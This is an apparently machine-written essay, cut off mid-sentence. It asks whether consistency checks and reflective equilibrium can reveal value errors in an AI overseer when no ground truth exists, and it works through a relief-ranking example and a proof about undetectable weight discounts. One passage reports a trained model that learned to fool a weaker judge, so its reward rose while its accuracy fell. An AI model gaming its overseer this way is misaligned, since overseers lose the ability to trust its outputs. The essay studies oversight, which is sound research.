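# Whether cross-checking can detect errors in an overseer's values without external ground truth

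## Oversight without ground truth, and what a cross-check tests

A cross-check tests judgments by comparing them with one another, or with the principles of the person who made them, when there is no list of correct answers. Cross-checks matter in supervising AI systems because the overseer (the person, group or model whose judgments decide which behaviour a system is rewarded for and which actions it may take) often lacks ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct independently of the judgments being tested. A cross-check can show that an overseer has been inconsistent, but it is harder to say whether it can show that the overseer holds a mistaken value. Moral philosophers debated this question long before language models were trained on human ratings.

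### Why the answers are missing

Where ground truth exists, developers use it. For example, an answer checker can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists some tasks that have no ground-truth labels: summarising long documents, open-ended research, and weighing subjective value judgments against each other. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the grading.) People can judge some things without explicit criteria, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The lack of criteria becomes a problem when human judgement is also systematically flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with both properties hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

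Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from getting the evidence that would test it. A court that jails a suspect, for example, never learns whether he would have reoffended on bail. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this case to explain why legal judgments are so hard to score. And when a system knows more than its overseer, she may be unable to tell whether its work is good or only looks good.

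Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a target of feedback as good as the overseer would give if she understood every reason behind the system's output and could reflect on it without limit. Nearly all the proposals for getting closer to that target use AI systems to help with oversight.

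Amplification gives an overseer many assistants or much more thinking time, so that she can judge what she could not judge alone. It usually relies on decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, answering them separately and combining the results. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. The DeepMind document gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. No lawyer could check all of it in reasonable time, but a rival system can point to a few faulty lines that a person can judge quickly.

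Some evidence supports debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which reading a debate raised judges' accuracy on little-known scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Accuracy held up when a critic argued against the model. The experimenters had the correct answers in both cases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that without a source of truth, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. So these results are little guide to how debate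 would handle a question like whose suffering counts for more.

The methods also leave some judgements to the overseer. Bowkis and colleagues note that when a hard question breaks into parts, some parts still require judgement, though they may be easier to judge than the whole.

### Errors of fact, of reasoning and of value

Irving and Askell write that people may answer questions wrongly because they lack knowledge, have limited capacity to think a problem through, or have biases, including ethical ones such as favouring their own group. That list contains three different kinds of mistake, which are easiest to see in a single person, such as an overseer whose rankings of relief programmes train a model that will later do the ranking itself.

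She makes an error of fact if she ranks a well-drilling programme near the bottom because she wrongly believes the district already has clean water. She makes an error of reasoning if she has all her facts right but compares one programme's five-year total with another's one-year total. She makes a value error, a mistake about what matters or how much, if she counts harm to members of one ethnic group at three-tenths of the same harm to anyone else, and would still do so after someone had corrected all her factual beliefs and inferences.

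The proviso about correcting her other beliefs rules out cases where the discount comes from a factual mistake. Suppose she discounts the harm because she thinks members of the group recover faster from the same injury. Then her weight of three-tenths rests on a factual error that medical records could correct. In what follows, she agrees that the harm is the same for everyone but still gives it less weight when it happens to members of the group.

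Writers on oversight disagree about what makes her weight a mistake rather than a difference in outlook. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists moral blind spots among the sources of human error and assumes that the quality of a model's outputs is knowable in theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes theoretical work that assumes the opposite, in which a human occasionally supplies a judgment to a computation and that judgment is taken to define what is correct. On that second assumption, the relief overseer could not be wrong about the three-tenths.

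### The back of the target

Errors also differ in how they are distributed, and this determines which ones a comparison can detect. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the differences with four teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Another team's shots cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. A third team's shots scatter around the centre, and a fourth team's scatter around a point off-centre.

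From the back of the targets, a viewer can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. The viewer can still tell which two teams' shots are scattered, but can't tell the accurate team from the one with the bent sight, because their tight clusters look exactly alike.

Scatter is random error, which anyone can measure without knowing the right answer. The same excerpt cites a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. That gap shows something is wrong in the court, even if nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Systematic error is a steady lean in one direction, and it can't be detected from the back of the target, where the bullseye isn't visible.

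Random and systematic errors also need different remedies. Random errors average out over repeated judgments. If the relief overseer gives a weight of 0.2 one day and 0.4 the next, the average over enough repetitions will settle on 0.3. If the right weight is 1, averaging only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes the same distinction for debate. More sampling deals with noise, but if the human is systematically wrong, the procedure has to find different questions that avoid the fault. The post assumes that the human errs on at most some small fraction of questions, without knowing which ones. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could verify that fraction by experiment when so many of the questions have no ground truth. The reply was that more people, with more expertise and more time, can sometimes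 supply better answers to compare against. That seems right for questions about wells and arithmetic, but if the whole team shares the overseer's weight, a larger team may well give 0.3 too.

Agreement can increase while errors remain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that an AI model had got wrong. Panels of three people working without AI assistance answered 36.7% of them correctly, compared with 20.6% for panels who saw three candidate answers from an AI assistant, each with a short rationale. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. Someone checking the panels' answers against the model's would have found that the assisted panels agreed with it more often on these questions, and might have been reassured.

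Experiments can expose systematic errors of fact. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues recall that it took the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to overturn this belief. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have revealed the error. It is much less clear what kind of test could reveal an error in a value.

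### What a consistency check is

The narrowest kind of cross-check looks only for contradiction. Fluri and colleagues give it an exact form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be some questions, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) the answers that a person or model gives, and y₁, …, yₙ the true answers, which exist but which nobody knows. A consistency check is a pair of relations, P and Q, such that

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds among the questions, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold among the true answers.

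The tester finds questions that satisfy P and checks whether the answers satisfy Q. If they do not, at least one answer is wrong, but the check does not show which.

The clearest examples involve probabilities. "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" and "Will half of it or less be women in 2035?" are negations of each other (that is P), so their probabilities must sum to one (that is Q). A forecaster who answers 0.7 and 0.5 has made a mistake, and we can detect it before 2035. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a real case involving stock returns. A model put the chance that the next day's return would fall in one band at 0.4000, the chance of the neighbouring band at 0.3833, and the chance of the two bands together at 0.8167. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. Someone could place a set of bets against the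 model at those odds, known as a Dutch book, that would earn about 1.1% of the total stake whatever the stock did.

A failed check proves an error, but a passed check proves much less, because answers can be consistent and still be false. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly coherent even though he is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Repairing inconsistencies does not guarantee an improvement either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling a model's conflicting forecasts. Two of them removed every violation the team measured, but one made the forecasts 2.79% better by Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome) and the other made them 3.98% worse.

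Still, consistency is some evidence of accuracy about facts. Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent forecasters were generally more accurate. But Andrews and Sarkar could only learn this by scoring the forecasts against what the stocks later did.

When the questions are about values, two parts of the definition need care. One is the assumption that true answers exist, and the other is Q, because a violation of Q shows an error only if we know that Q holds among the true answers. For probabilities, arithmetic guarantees that it does. The bail experiment that Fluri and colleagues ran has no such guarantee. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to decide bail for 1,560 suspects and then altered the criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail and then granted it after the researchers had made the suspect's record worse. Almost anyone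 would call that a mistake, but the rule it breaks, that a worse record should not help a suspect, is a judgment about how bail ought to work. It can serve as a check because hardly anybody rejects it.

### An overseer who passes

Suppose the relief overseer is ranking three programmes that each spare people the same harm. Programme A spares 10 members of the disfavoured group, Programme B spares 4 other people, and Programme C spares 5 members of the group and 2 others. She counts each member of the group at 0.3 and everyone else at 1, so A is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 to her, B is worth 4, and C is worth 5 × 0.3 + 2 = 3.5. She therefore ranks B first, C second and A third.

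| Programme | Group members spared | Others spared | Value at her weights | Value at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |

Her order is B, C, A. It must be transitive (if she ranks one programme above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third) because she gives each programme a single number and ranks them by those numbers. Rewording does not change her order, since she multiplies 10 by 0.3 whether she is told that A "spares ten people" or that without A "ten more people will suffer". If A is split into two programmes of five people each, she values them at 1.5 apiece, which still adds up to 3. She will also give the same answers if asked again next week.

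With equal weights, the order is A, C, B, the exact reverse of B, C, A. Both orders pass the same tests, so the tests can't show which is correct, just as the back of a target shows how tightly the shots cluster but not how close they are to the bullseye.

The cross-check finds a conflict only if the overseer also affirms the principle that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Then P is "both programmes prevent the same harm, and one prevents it for more people", Q is "the one that prevents it for more people ranks higher", and her preference for B over A contradicts Q. She cannot consistently keep the principle, the ranking and her admission that the harms are the same, but logic does not determine which she should drop. She could raise the weight to 1, or she could decide that equal harms count equally except where this group is concerned. Either change would make her consistent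 again.

Besides testing her judgments for consistency, we can check whether they support one another, how she came by them, and what other people think of the same cases. The question is whether any of these checks can show, without ground truth, that 0.3 is the wrong number.

The most hopeful view is that an overseer can find errors in her values by checking them for coherence. As she adjusts her particular judgments and general principles to fit each other, aiming for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a bad value will conflict with so many of her other beliefs that she has to drop it. Critics object that a value error consistent with everything else she believes will survive every check she can run. Some reply that such errors are rare, because most bad values depend on false beliefs about the people concerned, and evidence can correct those beliefs. Others would test her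 impartiality directly, for instance by asking whether she would accept counting one group at three-tenths if she didn't know which group she belonged to. She could also trace where that weight came from, and trust it less if its causes had nothing to do with whether it was right. A final proposal is to stop relying on one overseer and compare her with others who differ from her, perhaps starting with the people she counts at three-tenths.

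## The case that coherence can correct values

When the relief overseer's ranking conflicts with the principle that equal harms count equally, she can restore consistency by dropping either one. Philosophers who defend coherence as a test of values think the rest of her beliefs will usually settle which one to drop. They hold that the judgments in a coherent set must support one another as well as be consistent, so she may come to doubt a judgment simply because nothing else she believes gives her a reason to hold it.

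### From logic to ethics

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955, in a discussion of logic that *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) quotes at length. Goodman asked what justifies a rule of deduction, and answered that we check rules against the particular inferences we accept, and inferences against the rules. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous because the agreement between rules and inferences supports both.

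John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he named it reflective equilibrium and replaced accepted inferences with considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, he required that the person making such a judgment be well enough informed, not be frightened or upset, and not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The relief overseer meets all three conditions when she ranks four strangers above ten members of the disfavoured group, so her ranking counts as a considered judgment.

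Rawls also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. That filter could remove the judgments she needs. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality but has no clear idea of it. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the start, he loses the ones that reflection might have strengthened.

Narrow reflective equilibrium means finding principles that fit a person's initial judgments, with only minor smoothing. The overseer is already in narrow equilibrium, since "count members of the group at three-tenths" fits her rankings perfectly. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as psychology, economics and what a person is. Any of her judgments may change in the process. Rawls called even our firmest convictions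 provisional fixed points, and he allowed that someone's sense of justice might undergo a "radical shift".

Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, saw that appeals to background theories could be circular. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. She supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply her conclusion. But if she believes the theory about responsibility only because she already thought nobody should be very badly off, she has counted one conviction twice. Daniels therefore required background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments the principle explains. Philosophers call this the independence constraint.

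### One revision, step by step

The overseer starts by judging that Programme B, which spares four people outside the group, should rank above Programme A, which spares ten people in it. She also accepts the principle that equal harms count equally whoever suffers them, because it explains many of her other judgments, such as that a broken leg matters as much for a poor man as for a rich one.

She notices the conflict and first tries a small change to the weight. If she gives each member of the group a weight of w, A is worth 10w, B is worth 4, and C, which spares five members and two others, is worth 5w + 2. All three are worth 4 when w is 0.4, and at any higher weight her order reverses to A, C, B. Raising w to 0.5 would therefore satisfy the principle for these three programmes. But she would still put a programme sparing three other people above one sparing five members of the group,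 because 5 × 0.5 is only 2.5. For any weight below 1, there is some number n at which n + 1 members count for less than n other people, and above 1 the same problem arises in reverse. Only a weight of exactly 1 fits the principle in every case.

She could instead write an exception for the group into the principle. That would also be logically consistent, so she turns to what she believes about why harm is bad. She thinks doctors should treat pain in newborn babies, in patients with dementia who will soon forget it, and in animals. She decides that the best explanation for these judgments is that suffering is bad because of what it is like for whoever undergoes it. None of the judgments concerns the ethnic group, so the theory meets Daniels's constraint. She has already agreed that the harm is the same for members of the group, so the theory gives her no basis for an exception. A theory that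 the group has lower moral standing would support one, but she would be counting one conviction twice if her only reason for believing that theory were that it fits her rankings.

So she gives up the ranking and raises the weight to 1, which reverses her original order.

Defenders can fairly call this a change of value. She resolved the conflict by relying on something else she cares about, not by learning anything new about injuries or recovery times. She also did more than correct an inference, because better logic would have revealed the conflict without telling her to resolve it this way rather than by making an exception. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a contrasting case, from Manuel Cordes, in which new facts prompted the change. British law had long barred courts from trying someone twice for the same offence. DNA testing brought that rule into conflict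 with people's views about particular cases, and the rule gave way.

The weak point is that the overseer's revision depends on her already holding an impartial view of suffering. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, concede that coherence can raise the credibility commitments already have but can't create it from nothing, so at least some of a person's commitments must be credible on their own. They find it plausible that a normal person's sense of which commitments are credible is reasonably accurate, and add that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to assume something similar. That is easy to grant for perception and memory, but for values it is close to the point in dispute, and critics object that bad starting judgments will give bad results.

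### A formal model

Much of this argument has gone on without anyone saying exactly what the procedure is. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote it down as rules that a computer can follow. Their simulated agent has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles. A fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from what. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three aims:

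- **Account** is how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments.
- **Systematicity** is how few principles the theory needs for the amount that it implies.
- **Faithfulness** is how much of the agent's initial set of commitments, C₀, survives.

The overall score is

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀),

where the three weights α add up to 1. Each measure has the form 1 − x², where x is a shortfall. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that the agent has denied or dropped, divided by the number of sentences under discussion (not counting their negations). For systematicity, it is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.

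The paper's main example has seven sentences with no content, only logical relations. The relief case can supply some content that fits those relations:

| Sentence | If equal harms count equally | If the group counts at three-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them | True | False |
| 2. Harm to the group counts at three-tenths | False | True |
| 3. Harm to women counts the same as harm to men | True | Open |
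| 4. A should rank above B | True | False |
| 5. Sparing ten members of the group is better than sparing five | True | True |
| 6. B should rank above C | False | True |
| 7. Relief staff should record who belongs to the group | Open | True |

In one of the paper's cases the agent begins by accepting sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5. This would be an overseer who endorses the discount but is unwilling to rank four people above ten. Her commitments are inconsistent, because sentence 2 implies that 4 is false. In the best-scoring outcome, sentence 1 is her only principle and she gives up the discount. With the paper's weights (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity, 0.10 for faithfulness), this outcome scores about 0.998. If she organised her views around the discount instead, she could reach only about 0.992. Both theories are equally systematic and can match her final commitments perfectly, so the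 difference comes entirely from faithfulness. She gives up one initial commitment if she drops the discount and two if she builds on it.

The same arithmetic can favour the discount. Suppose she starts with sentences 2, 5 and 6 and the denial of 4, a set of judgments much closer to those of the overseer in the running example. Then a theory built on the discount scores a perfect 1, and one built on equal weights scores 0.982. In both cases, the value that fits more of her starting judgments scores higher.

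To find an equilibrium, the agent picks the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends and that no step lowers the score. They ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of cases the agent reached the highest score available from her starting point, and in 75% of those cases her theory implied all of her commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they randomly varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

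So the commitments improve in the sense that Z goes up, but Z can't go down, because the agent makes only changes that raise it or leave it alone. The simulations show that someone who revises one side at a time will usually get to the best arrangement open to her. Z doesn't measure whether the commitments are true. The model also covers only narrow equilibrium, although its designers suggest that background theories could enter through the list of valid arguments.

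Another old complaint is that the procedure is too conservative. The philosopher Richard Brandt said it seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tested this by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures in 11,250 set-ups. The first procedure reduces the initial commitments to a minimal set of axioms and fits everything to those. The second keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. With one of the two weight settings tested, the model moved less far from its starting point than the first procedure and preserved more inconsistencies than the second. With the other setting, it did better than both procedures.

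Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, provided that account and systematicity are weighted heavily. The dissertation *Virtuously Circular* found a similar dependence across 276,000 set-ups. Among end points with the highest available score, an average of 74% were full equilibria when account outweighed faithfulness, and only 13% when it did not. This partly answers Brandt, because the procedure can take people far from where they began. But it does not fix the weights, and an overseer who is very attached to her first judgments could set them so that she hardly moves. Distance is also a poor measure of improvement, since a person can move far from a good value.

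### How the idea entered AI alignment

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use reflective equilibrium to describe what an aligned AI system should aim for. They imagine a person who has access to all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as she likes, and has someone to point out her biases in a way that helps her avoid them. They suggest that alignment could mean matching the answer she would give under those conditions.

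This defines a target, whereas Rawls described a procedure for fitting judgments to principles. Irving and Askell describe a better-equipped judge but leave open how she gets from her present values to her final ones. Whether their definition removes the relief overseer's three-tenths depends on what counts as a bias. If it is one, the definition removes it by stipulation. If it is simply one of her values, it could remain however much she knew and however long she thought.

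Irving and Askell are themselves cautious about the idea. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even at equilibrium. They also think debates between AI systems might end up unbiased if the judge is willing to adjust once a debater has exposed her bias, but might end up worse if she is happy to hear it confirmed. They offer this as an intuition for experiments to test.

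Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, draws a bolder comparison, treating the training of language models as already something like a search for wide equilibrium. In this comparison, the raw text a model first trains on corresponds to unfiltered moral intuitions, and people's rankings of the model's answers correspond to considered judgments. The tendencies the model learns correspond to principles, and ethical theory, law and science are the background theories. Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, the constitution.

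The likeness partly holds, since developers do go back and forth between examples and rules. But Brophy lists the constitution, or drafts of it, under considered judgments, principles and background theories. Daniels's constraint is meant to prevent this double counting, because a document can't independently support itself. Brophy acknowledges several of the differences. The designers, not the model, do the reflecting. They supply the constitution as instructions, without the independent support that a background theory needs, and they mostly want safe behaviour rather than justified belief. The constitution also stays fixed in the versions Brophy discusses, so a troubling case can change the model's behaviour but not the principles. Brophy would like such cases to prompt changes to the constitution too.

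The paper reports no experiments, so it is best read as a proposal for how developers might work. If the people ranking a model's answers all share the relief overseer's discount, training will make the model better at reproducing it. A revision like the overseer's will happen only if someone compares the rankings with a principle the raters also hold and is willing to change either one.

### Whether the rivals do any better

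The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" in ethics. He thinks we should weigh judgments of every level of generality against one another, giving no level automatic priority, and that we can consider a supposed rival method as part of the same process. Defenders add that the rival methods depend on judgments we already accept, even if their proponents deny it.

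Some critics of reflective equilibrium seem to rely on intuitions themselves. Peter Singer thinks that many of our judgments about particular cases are emotional reactions left over from evolution and shouldn't be central to moral theory. But Beisbart and Brun point out that he also calls some basic moral principles "rational intuitions". Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett attacked reflective equilibrium because it could justify the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. But they took it as "completely obvious" that people who reason that way are following an invalid rule.

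Brandt proposed testing desires by asking whether they would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This is a harder case because the test requires no moral judgments as input. But someone still has to accept that surviving it counts in a desire's favour, and the facts about the desire don't establish that.

Every method seems to rely somewhere on a judgment its users already accept, but that doesn't make every method reflective equilibrium. Joseph Raz complained that if reflective equilibrium can absorb all its rivals, it isn't a method at all. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon grants that the charge is "largely correct", but says his view still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another should be ignored. Singer does decide this in advance. Under Scanlon's procedure, the relief overseer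 would weigh her ranking of B above A alongside her principles, and she might keep it. Singer would give such a gut reaction little or no weight, but only because he already trusts impartial principles more than rankings, and she may not.

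## The case that a consistent value error survives every check

The relief overseer could correct her weight because she already believed that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it. Another overseer might believe that harm matters more the closer the victim is to her own people. That principle explains why she puts her children before her neighbours' children and her neighbours before strangers, and she thinks it also explains her weight of 0.3. It seems to meet Daniels's independence constraint too, because her judgments about children and neighbours have nothing to do with the ethnic group. Even if 0.3 is the wrong weight, it conflicts with nothing else she believes. Lock-in occurs when a value error survives every cross-check because it is consistent with everything else the overseer believes.

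### The argument and its proof

A consistency check shows only whether the answers to questions related by P satisfy Q. So if two overseers' answers satisfy Q in exactly the same cases, the check can't distinguish the overseers, and adding more checks of that kind won't help.

That much is true by definition. What needs proof is that weights of 1.0 and 0.3 really do produce answers like this. Write a relief programme as a pair (m, n), where m is the average number of group members it would spare and n is the average number of other people. An overseer with weight w values it at

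V_w(m, n) = wm + n.

The operation T multiplies the first number in a programme by 0.3, so that (m, n) becomes (0.3m, n). For any programme p, V₀.₃(p) = V₁(T(p)). That is, the biased overseer gives p the value that an impartial overseer would give T(p).

Many relations between programmes still hold after the shrinking. If one programme combines two others, its shrunken version combines their shrunken versions. If one spares twice as many people of each kind as another, it still does after both are shrunk. If one spares more group members than another and the same number of other people, that stays true too. These relations also hold under the reverse operation, which divides the first number by 0.3.

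Take any check whose relation P survives in both directions, and suppose that the impartial overseer always passes it.

1. Pick programmes p₁, …, pₙ that stand in relation P.
2. Their shrunken versions T(p₁), …, T(pₙ) also stand in relation P.
3. The impartial overseer passes the check on the shrunken versions, so the values V₁(T(p₁)), …, V₁(T(pₙ)) satisfy Q.
4. Those are the same numbers as V₀.₃(p₁), …, V₀.₃(pₙ), so the biased overseer passes the check on the original programmes.

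The same argument in reverse shows that the impartial overseer passes every check that the biased one passes. The argument holds for any positive weight, not just 0.3. For example, if Programme A (ten group members) is combined with Programme C (five members and two others), each overseer values the combination at the sum of its values for the two programmes, which is 10 + 7 = 17 at equal weights and 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 at the biased ones.

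Some relations do not survive the shrinking. Programme A spares ten people and Programme B spares four, but after shrinking, A counts as sparing only three. A check that the programme sparing more people ranks higher would therefore catch the biased overseer. A swap test, which exchanges the two numbers in a programme and checks whether its value changes, would also catch her. At equal weights, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both worth 10, but at her weights they are worth 3 and 10.

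If the correct weight were 0.3, the correct answers would fail the swap test. Anyone who uses the test to find errors has already ruled out that possibility by assuming that equal harms count equally. That principle is a value premise, and neither arithmetic nor logic forbids a weight of 0.3. The tester may be right to apply the swap test, but she is then judging the overseer by a value that the overseer doesn't hold.

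The proof covers tests for contradiction, but defenders of coherence also ask that beliefs support one another, and a similar difficulty arises there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls it the alternative systems objection: for any coherent system of beliefs, we can conceive of another that is just as coherent and incompatible with the first. Philosophers who think coherence justifies factual beliefs mostly respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. The philosopher Paul Thagard, for instance, grants observation reports some acceptability of their own before asking what they cohere with. This approach suits the overseer's beliefs about wells, since someone can go and look at them. It is much less clear what anyone could look at to find out how much a person's suffering should count.

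### Confidence is not credibility

Considered judgments are the obvious candidates for the role that observations play in other fields. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a normative belief matches how much the belief deserves to be believed. Without such a reason, the outcome might be a "coherent fiction", a phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium.

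Brandt thought moral judgments lack the kind of track record that makes confident memories credible. If someone is confident that she left her car in the garage, we treat her confidence as evidence because people who remember such things usually do find their cars there. The overseer may be 95% sure that 0.3 is the right moral weight, but nobody can count how often people that sure about a moral weight turned out to be correct.

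Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call a similar complaint the Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection. They imagine a computer program that sorts whatever claims a user enters into a coherent set. If a resolute racist enters his strongly held views, the program will return a more coherent version of them. A filter on the inputs could prevent this, but then the filter, rather than the sorting, would be removing the racist views. They also point out that Rawls's filter, which excludes judgments by people who stand to gain or lose, would, taken literally, require members of racial minorities to leave out their judgments about racial equality. In the relief case, it would admit the overseer's ranking but exclude an objection from one of the people she discounts.

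Ellis and McBrayer nonetheless defend the method. They think people should start with whatever seems true to them, because if something seems true, that is a reason to believe it until they find a reason to doubt it. When two judgments conflict, people should normally keep the one that seems more strongly true. Ellis and McBrayer give the example of a claim held at strength 0.8, which defeats its negation held at 0.6.

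This is a sensible answer to where to begin, because nobody can reason from premises that seem false to her, but it does little to answer Brandt's objection. If the discount seems right to the overseer with strength 0.8 and the principle of equal harms with strength 0.6, she should, other things being equal, give up the principle. By the same rule, an overseer with the opposite strengths should give up the discount and use a weight of 1.

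### Random killing and the coherent Caligula

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the objection with a more extreme example in 2010. They imagined someone who starts out firmly judging that morality requires killing people at random. That judgment could pass Rawls's filter for considered judgments, and he could then reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting his other views to fit it.

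Kelly and McGrath accept that a good method can lead to a false belief when its inputs are bad. A careful juror who sees convincing but forged evidence may convict an innocent man, and her mistake is no reason to change how jurors reason. But her belief is still reasonable, while the killer's is unreasonable as well as false. Kelly and McGrath think a good method shouldn't lead someone who follows it perfectly to an unreasonable belief. If it can, then following it is not enough to make beliefs reasonable, and whatever is missing has to come from the judgments people start with.

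Defenders have answered this in several ways, which don't fit together very well. Carl Knight compares the killer with a scientist whose unshakeable belief in creationism spoils his findings even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. Nobody abandons the scientific method because of him. The comparison does show that reflective equilibrium isn't the only method that fails people whose starting beliefs are bad enough. However, fossils and radiometric dates turn up whatever the creationist believes, so he has to keep explaining them away. The killer may never have to explain anything away if his other values fit his conviction.

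Yuri Cath suggests that people who start with views so far from ours might not be unreasonable to reach a perverse equilibrium. This defends the method by making "reasonable" a weaker claim. Even if the relief overseer's discount is reasonable in this sense, an AI developer would still want to know whether to train a model on it.

T. M. Scanlon says we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that he is justified in believing what he found. That seems right, but it means that reaching equilibrium does not guarantee justification, which is most of what Kelly and McGrath wanted to show.

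Further reflection might still unsettle the killer. In 1999, Allan Gibbard removed that possibility by imagining an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* uses him to illustrate a familiar complaint about constructivism, the view that a person's own judgments determine what she has reason to do. If Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and all his judgments cohere, then constructivism seems to imply that he does have that reason.

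The example is more telling because the constructivist Sharon Street has a demanding idea of coherence. On her account, someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately is committed to having a reason to take a plane if that is the only way, even if she hasn't realised it. Street also explains how to settle conflicts. Suppose someone thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. The judgment about her health prevails because far more of her other judgments support it and depend on it.

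Caligula could meet both requirements. If torture requires dungeons, coherence commits him to having a reason to build them. If he sometimes feels an urge to spare a prisoner, but most of his other judgments support torture, then the urge is shallow and has to give way, just like the wish for chili. Becoming more coherent would make him more systematic about torture. A constructivist may deny that he is making a mistake, but anyone who thinks he is making one has to admit that no check on his coherence would reveal it.

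### When agreement is evidence

Another defense of coherence compares a person's judgments to witnesses in court. One unreliable witness proves little, but if several of them independently tell the same story, we tend to believe it. Perhaps many moral judgments that fit together support one another in the same way.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the comparison with witnesses in 1946, and later work in probability theory has made it precise. The following example is adapted from Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. A crime has ten equally likely suspects, including Smith, so the probability that Smith did it is 0.1. Two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both name him.

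Suppose first that each witness names the real culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.5/9, or about 0.056, if he is innocent. Each report naming him is therefore nine times as likely if he is guilty. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9. The first report raises them to 9 to 9, a probability of 0.5, and the second raises them to 81 to 9, a probability of 0.9.

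Now suppose that both witnesses guess. Each names Smith with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or not, so by Bayes's theorem the probability that he is guilty, given both reports, is

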